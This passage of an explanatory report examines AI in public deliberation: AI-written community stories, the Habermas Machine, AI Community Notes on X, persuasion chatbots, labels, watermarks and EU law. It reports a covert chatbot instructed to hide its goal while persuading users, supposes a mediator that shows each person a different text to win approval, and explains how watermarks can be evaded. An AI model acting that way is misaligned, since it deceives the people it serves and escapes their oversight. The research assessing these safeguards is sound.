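Parents gave these ratings before they learned that AI had written the stories, so the experiment can't show whether the extra trust would remain if the stories were labeled as AI-written. When the researchers told parents about the AI authorship, many didn't mind, but some were angry. One parent, who had thought the narrators were real people, wrote, "I feel I have been scammed." Readers were also bad at judging authorship, since 28% of those who saw lightly edited human comments thought AI had written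 them.

People in the district were more forgiving. Overney and colleagues interviewed 21 of them, and most accepted the use of AI once they heard how many comments there were and that people had checked the stories. One parent still objected that "we've just created an avatar parent". The interviewees had volunteered to give more feedback, and the district had employed or hired most of the research team, so other projects may get a less friendly reception.

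The links to real comments were meant to keep the stories accurate, but when the team checked 20 stories, reviewers judged the citations correct only 55% of the time. Visitors opened a citation in only 12% of active sessions on the site.

### Notes that both camps have to like

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, has used AI on a much larger scale. Volunteers write short notes to correct misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

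A simplified example shows how this differs from a majority vote. Suppose 90 raters belong to one camp and 10 to the other. All 90 rate a note 1 and all 10 rate it 0, so its average is 0.9. The system instead fits a line through the ratings, with the camps at +1 and −1, and scores the note by the line's value at the midpoint, which is 0.5. A second note that everybody rates 0.8 scores 0.8 under both methods, so it ranks above the first note in this system even though its average is lower.

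X began letting AI write Community Notes in September 2025, following a design from *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) in which people and AI both write notes but only people rate them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that the number of notes shown had grown by 86% a year later. Their own AI wrote 52% of the notes X showed in June 2026. They work for SpaceXAI, which runs the system, so they are evaluating their own work, although the notes and ratings are public.

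*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) provides an outside test, though Bakker also helped build the Habermas Machine. It compares 1,614 notes by Li and Bakker's own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, centrist and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. X showed a smaller share of the AI notes (13%) than of the human ones (18%), partly because AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post. Raters were also more likely to call the AI notes unnecessary, often because the AI had corrected a joke.

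A newer Community Notes feature is closer to the Habermas Machine, because an AI drafts a note and then revises it in response to people's suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,146 versions of such notes. The suggestions made the notes more helpful, but X showed the joint notes less often than notes written by people alone or by AI alone, mainly because too few people rated them. The AI often adopted factual corrections but rarely adopted subjective policy judgments.

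A fact-check covers much less than a shared narrative, and the rule that makes it trustworthy also limits which subjects it can address. In the town divided over whether its founder was a crook, hardly any note about his character would persuade both sides. De and colleagues cite research showing that notes tend to appear on subjects that are easier to check.

### Who decides what counts as common ground?

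A group can only vote for the drafts it gets. If every draft in that town calls the founder "an important part of our history", residents can't choose one that says he stole the land. This is a serious risk because, as earlier sections showed, post-training tends to remove conflict from what models write. Tessler and colleagues prevented exact repeats among the Habermas Machine's drafts but did nothing else to make them diverse.

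Their main reply is that people can reject or criticise the drafts, and participants preferred the revised statements in about two-thirds of cases. They also point out that people can inspect the voting rule, so a group could choose one that gives minorities more weight. They suggest showing people their predicted rankings so they can correct mistakes. This matters most for people who write in non-standard English, because models may predict their preferences less accurately.

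Publishing the inputs would let outsiders check what the AI had left out. The team has put its questions and data online. In a real dispute, however, people may write frankly because their opinions are anonymous, and if those opinions were published, people in a small town could probably guess who wrote what.

Some critics object to the goal of reaching agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never meant deliberation to aim at consensus, and Oleart and Palomo Hernández's argument that technical fixes of this kind take the politics out of public life. A group may need to find out that it disagrees. Tessler and colleagues answer that a joint statement can record disagreement, for example by listing what the group accepts and what it still disputes. Polis, an older system, avoids the problem by mapping clusters of opinion instead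 of writing a joint statement.

#### Can minority views disappear?

There is fairly good evidence that AI-written statements don't steer small groups. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the round of criticism. But these weights measure only how far a statement leans for or against a proposal. A statement could balance the two sides correctly and still leave out the minority's reasons.

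Larger groups are riskier. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that a statement written to please thousands of people might be short and bland. They propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, then merging the tables' statements in stages. Suppose 100 residents share a grievance and one of them sits at each table. If each table's statement leaves out the lone dissenter's view, no statement mentions the grievance after the first round. If those 100 people instead sat together at ten tables, ten statements would include it.

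#### Does a statement that nobody wrote bind anybody?

People often accept texts they didn't write, such as contracts and constitutions, so human authorship can't be essential. In the British experiments, participants said in two-thirds of rounds that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. However, they only had to fill in a survey, not pay a tax or do physical work because of what the statement said.

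How a group reaches an agreement may matter more than who writes it. Members of these groups never talked to one another, so they had little chance to build the trust that would help them keep an agreement. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues for this reason that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. Tessler and colleagues accept that the lack of contact could make an agreement harder to carry out. They describe the AI's statements as proposals for people to approve or reject, not as binding decisions.

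### Mediation or persuasion?

The Habermas Machine chooses between drafts in nearly the same way as Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion system. The two systems differ in who sets the goal, who can reject the text, and whether everyone sees the same text.

| System | Who sets the goal | Who can reject the text | Who sees the same text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Habermas Machine | Researchers, who aim for the group's approval | Group members | The whole group |
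| School district stories | The district and its consultants | Reviewers on the project | Anyone who visits the site |
| AI notes on X | The company | Volunteer raters | Everyone who sees the post |
| Covert chatbot in Kalla's experiment | The researcher, who opposes each user's view | Each user, without knowing the aim | One user |

An AI mediator's position should depend on what the group writes, whereas a persuader, such as a chatbot that debunks conspiracy theories, has a position before anyone else speaks. One could test a mediator by giving it the same opinions with the majority and minority swapped, and checking that the statement it writes now favors the other side.

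People's right to reject an AI's text matters less if the same AI has already filtered their choices. SpaceXAI trained one of its note-writing models on what raters had found helpful, and its system deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. Raters still decide which notes X shows, but for 42% of the posts with a helpful note, they had no human proposal to compare it with. The news site Indicator complained in May 2026 that power over Community Notes was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that only 27 AI accounts had enrolled.

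A mediator that aimed only for approval would have a reason to show each person a different text. It could promise upstream farmers a deep ditch and downstream farmers a shallow one, and win more support than any single honest text could, but the group would have no shared plan to act on.

*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and lets AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and replying take so much time. That would make it easier for large groups to take part. But if the representatives also approve the final text, a town could reach an agreement that none of its residents had read.

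## Which safeguards work, and what do they cost?

Showing people what a chatbot's operator has told it to argue for has the best experimental support of any safeguard. In a British experiment, this cut the chatbot's persuasive effect by about half. Telling people only that they were talking to an AI made no measurable difference, although European law now requires that disclosure. Other safeguards act on the models, on the accounts that spread AI text or on the companies in control, and most have been tested much less.

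### Labels that readers can see

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest were not told who wrote it. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The AI label changed that effect by only 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), even though 94.6% of those who saw the label believed it.

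Some older studies seem to disagree. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people rated the same arguments as less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. Both results may be right, because people can rate an argument lower and still change their minds after reading it.

The messages in the American experiment relied on evidence, and few people had firm views on the four policies. Gallegos and colleagues expect a label to matter more for personal, human-sounding writing. That would fit the reaction of some American parents, who were angry to learn that AI had written first-person stories they had trusted. It also suggests that labels might matter more for a town's story about itself than for a policy brief.

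Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested labels in live conversations. Their 1,500 British participants talked with a chatbot that a campaign had supposedly sent to promote a policy. One group saw no label. A second saw a prominent "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner throughout it. For a third group, the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

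| What participants saw | Change in support (points) |
| --- | --- |
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The plain label probably failed because people already knew they were talking with an AI. In every group, 98% or 99% of people said afterwards that they had talked with one, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing a label.

The instructions worked better, but that result comes from one experiment with one model, on issues where persuasion is fairly easy. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr don't know which part of the card mattered, and people may stop noticing such cards if they see them every day. Warnings have also failed elsewhere. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people who read that an AI tended to flatter its users trusted it slightly less but were about as likely to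 take its advice. Warnings about a biased writing assistant didn't protect its users either. Perhaps the British card succeeded because it named the exact position, so people knew which claims to discount.

Labels cost almost nothing to display, but campaigns have little reason to display the kind that works, which discloses the instructions behind their messages. Participants who saw the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A health ministry encouraging vaccination would face the same problem as a propagandist. Operators could also write false disclosures, so somebody would have to check them.

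These experiments measured people's own attitudes, but a label could also change what they expect others to do. Upham's residents would have expected 720 volunteers, enough to mend the sea wall, if they had known how widely their neighbours used the chatbot. If they had also thought that an AI label would put off a quarter of the believers, they would have expected 540 and stayed at home, even if the label had put off nobody.

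### Marks that only software can read

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets software recognise AI text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method, which Google DeepMind developed. When several words would do equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey", a model normally picks one at random. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice instead. Readers see nothing unusual, but anyone with the key can check whether the choices match it more often than chance would predict.

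A watermark is much easier to detect in a long text than in a short one. If a text has *n* points at which two words would do equally well, a human writer will match the watermark's key at about half of them by chance, with a standard deviation of √*n* / 2. A marked text might still match at 60% of them after some editing. With 25 such points, that is 15 matches, and about one human text in five would have at least as many. With 400 points, it is 240 matches, which fewer than one human text in 20,000 would reach.

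The watermark gets weaker as people edit the text, and replacing every word removes it. GeekWire notes that an ordinary paraphrase rarely erases it if the text is long enough. It is easier to use a model that doesn't add a watermark. Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls the software that picks the words, and can leave the watermark out. A missing watermark therefore doesn't prove that a person wrote the text, as Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* acknowledges.

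A watermark's presence doesn't prove much about authorship either. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to tidy up or translate their own releases could add an AI watermark to them. According to Anthropic, light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's words to detect, but a translation carries the full mark because Claude chose every word. Watermarks trace wording, as do the detectors that estimate AI's share of the web, so they are a poor guide to where a story came from.

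Google DeepMind found no significant difference in users' ratings when it watermarked some of its Gemini chatbot's answers, although critics had also complained that watermarks make writing worse. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, Uuk (2026) reports a reply to that complaint from Kalina Bontcheva, who helped lead the drafting of the EU's code on marking. She says quality suffers only in very short texts, and the code exempts anything under about 150 words. That exemption covers most social media posts, which are what an AI swarm mainly writes.

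Access is the bigger limitation for now. Anthropic offers its text detector only to approved organisations, such as regulators, newsrooms and researchers. Under the EU code, developers have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, so that a fact-checker doesn't have to try each company's in turn.

### Testing models for persuasion

A developer could measure how persuasive a model is before releasing it. OpenAI used to track persuasion as one of four risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting on their own. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks three categories and leaves persuasion out. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company's recent models had already reached "medium" risk on persuasion.

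OpenAI explained that its Model Spec already prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, and that it builds safeguards to support that rule. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that persuasion had also disappeared from the company's list of risks to research. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

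OpenAI's decision has some merit, because the framework is meant for severe harm and Kalla's eight-week experiment suggests that covert persuasion in everyday use is weak. But a rule about customer use can't replace measuring how persuasive the model is. Without that measurement, outsiders can't tell whether a new version is twice as persuasive as the last.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, helped run the large British persuasion experiments of 2025. Academic teams have published some of the most useful results on newer models, usually after those models were released. One example is Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison with human debaters.

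Cost is not a good reason to skip testing. Gallegos and colleagues calculated that they needed 500 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Comparing two models would therefore take 1,000 people and cost about $2,400, at the $2.39 per conversation that Chen and colleagues estimated for paid survey-takers. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many people and cost about $9,600.

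The gaps in such a test are harder to address. Extra training made a small open model about 50% more persuasive, so a result for the released version may not hold for a customised one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the 2025 framework for no longer requiring safety tests of customised models. A test on individuals also can't show what happens when a thousand copies of a model pose as a crowd.

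### Finding fake accounts

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for coordinated accounts continuously, with public audits. They expect the people running these accounts to adapt, for example by copying the rhythms of real protest movements, so they aim to make swarms more expensive to run, not to stop them entirely.

False alarms are the main drawback of detection. Suppose 10,000 of a platform's million accounts belong to a swarm, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of real users. It flags 9,000 fake accounts and 19,800 real ones, so more than two-thirds of the flagged accounts belong to real people. Many could be members of a union or a protest group who really did post at the same time. Labelling suspicious posts, or letting users hide them, would harm these people less than deleting their accounts.

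The other approach is to make users prove that they are human. A limit of one account per person would have solved the problem in the town forum where 90 fake accounts silenced the founder's critics. But fingerprint and iris scans create privacy risks, thieves can hijack verified accounts, and millions of people have no identity documents. Real-name rules also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. Schroeder and colleagues therefore suggest verified but anonymous posting. A trusted body could confirm that a user is human and issue a digital token, which the platform would accept without learning the user's name.

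They also suggest a symbolic subscription fee. At $1 a month, the 20 million fake members needed to make up a quarter of a country of 60 million people would cost $20 million a month. The 90 fake members in the town forum would cost $90 a month. Fees would protect nations, which are hard to flood with fake accounts anyway, but do almost nothing for small communities. Verification also does nothing about cyborg propaganda, because the accounts belong to real people.

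Platforms would have to implement most of these safeguards, but they benefit from fake accounts, which inflate the activity figures that attract advertisers. Schroeder and colleagues propose that advertising markets and app stores drop platforms that don't comply. Their paper reports no trial of any of its proposals.

### Opening up the instructions

Companies can publish their chatbots' system prompts, but xAI had already done so when Grok failed in July 2025, and a prompt in an online archive reaches only people who look for it. The British experiment gives a reason to show users the prompt directly, because its successful card was in effect a system prompt that people read before they started talking.

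A dated log of every change to a chatbot would help outside auditors, who could ask the chatbot the same questions before and after each change. Suppose that half of its answers about a party's founders are favourable, and a new instruction raises this to 60%. An auditor would need about 400 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Detecting a rise to 52% with the same probability would take about 10,000 answers from each. Software can collect that many cheaply, but only if the company keeps the old version available.

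Audits of this kind can find a slant that comes from training data, which a published prompt would not reveal. They can't establish what a neutral answer would have been. They also miss personalised answers unless people run the questions on their own accounts, as in the Princeton audit. Wider access to real conversations would help more, but it would intrude much more on privacy. Developers may want to keep some instructions secret, such as those for spotting misuse.

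### What European law covers

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulation and has applied since February 2025. An AI system breaks this ban only if it uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour, seriously impair their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission says regulators should read the ban narrowly because the fines are so high.

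Kalla's covert chatbot might count as deceptive, but it shifted people's views so little that a regulator would struggle to show significant harm. The Commission also excludes lawful persuasion from the ban, describing it as open about its aims and based on relevant and accurate information. A chatbot that hides its purpose and misleads people with carefully chosen true facts doesn't fit that description, but the ban would still not cover it unless it was likely to cause significant harm.

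Article 50 of the EU AI Act sets disclosure rules that have applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments that came into force a few days earlier gave systems already on the market a grace period for adding machine-readable marks to their output, which ended on 2 December, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Chatbots must make clear that they are AI, and publishers must visibly label some AI-written text. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover. Article 50 doesn't restrict what anyone uses AI for, as the law firm Paul Weiss points out.

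The duty to label text covers only text that informs the public on matters of public interest. It does not apply if a person has properly reviewed the text and somebody takes legal responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission (2026) gives examples in its non-binding guidelines.

| AI-written text | Does it need a visible label? |
| --- | --- |
| Newspaper's summary of a council decision, with no editorial check | Yes |
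| The same summary, checked by a responsible editor | No |
| Self-published book on climate change that nobody has reviewed | Yes |
| Fantasy novel | No |
| News summary that only the chatbot's user sees | No |

Review must include at least checking the facts, so a spell-check doesn't count. Officials who checked the facts in a model's draft of a history textbook and took responsibility for it wouldn't have to label it as AI-written. This exemption makes sense if the worry is unchecked errors. It is poorly suited to shared narratives, because it can exempt the stories most likely to take hold, which are those with an institution behind them.

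So neither article prevents anyone from telling millions of people an accurate but one-sided story. Article 50 may require a label, but usually a kind that made no difference in the experiments. China's Interim Measures do cover such stories, because they regulate what AI systems write as well as how they present it. But the Chinese tests could easily allow a one-sided account of the nation's heroes and might exclude a balanced one.

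### Can a state regulate stories without judging them?

The free-speech objection is that a government with the power to decide which stories are manipulative will use that power against stories that hurt it. Schroeder and colleagues note that politicians are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information, and that officials could enforce a badly designed rule selectively against platforms they dislike. They worry most about one of their own proposals, in which clearly labelled AI agents would answer detected campaigns with counter-narratives, because a government could use the same agents to drown out its critics.

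The usual reply is that regulators can enforce a disclosure rule without judging whether a story is true. They can ask whether an account belongs to a person, who is paying, and what the operator told the chatbot to do. The EU already takes this approach to political advertising, requiring advertisements to be identified as political and to name their sponsor. These rules don't cover chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think they are a better model than the AI label.

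This is a good answer to the worst version of the objection, but officials would still have some discretion over what counts as a matter of public interest. A newspaper with an editor can avoid the label more easily than a lone self-published author, which favours established voices. Disclosure can also turn people against a campaign that has done nothing illegal, as it did in the British experiment.

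Disclosing a purpose also works only if somebody has one. Nobody told gpt-4o-mini to keep writing stories in which a festival saves a village. A card quoting its instructions would have shown readers in 236 countries only a simple request for a story.
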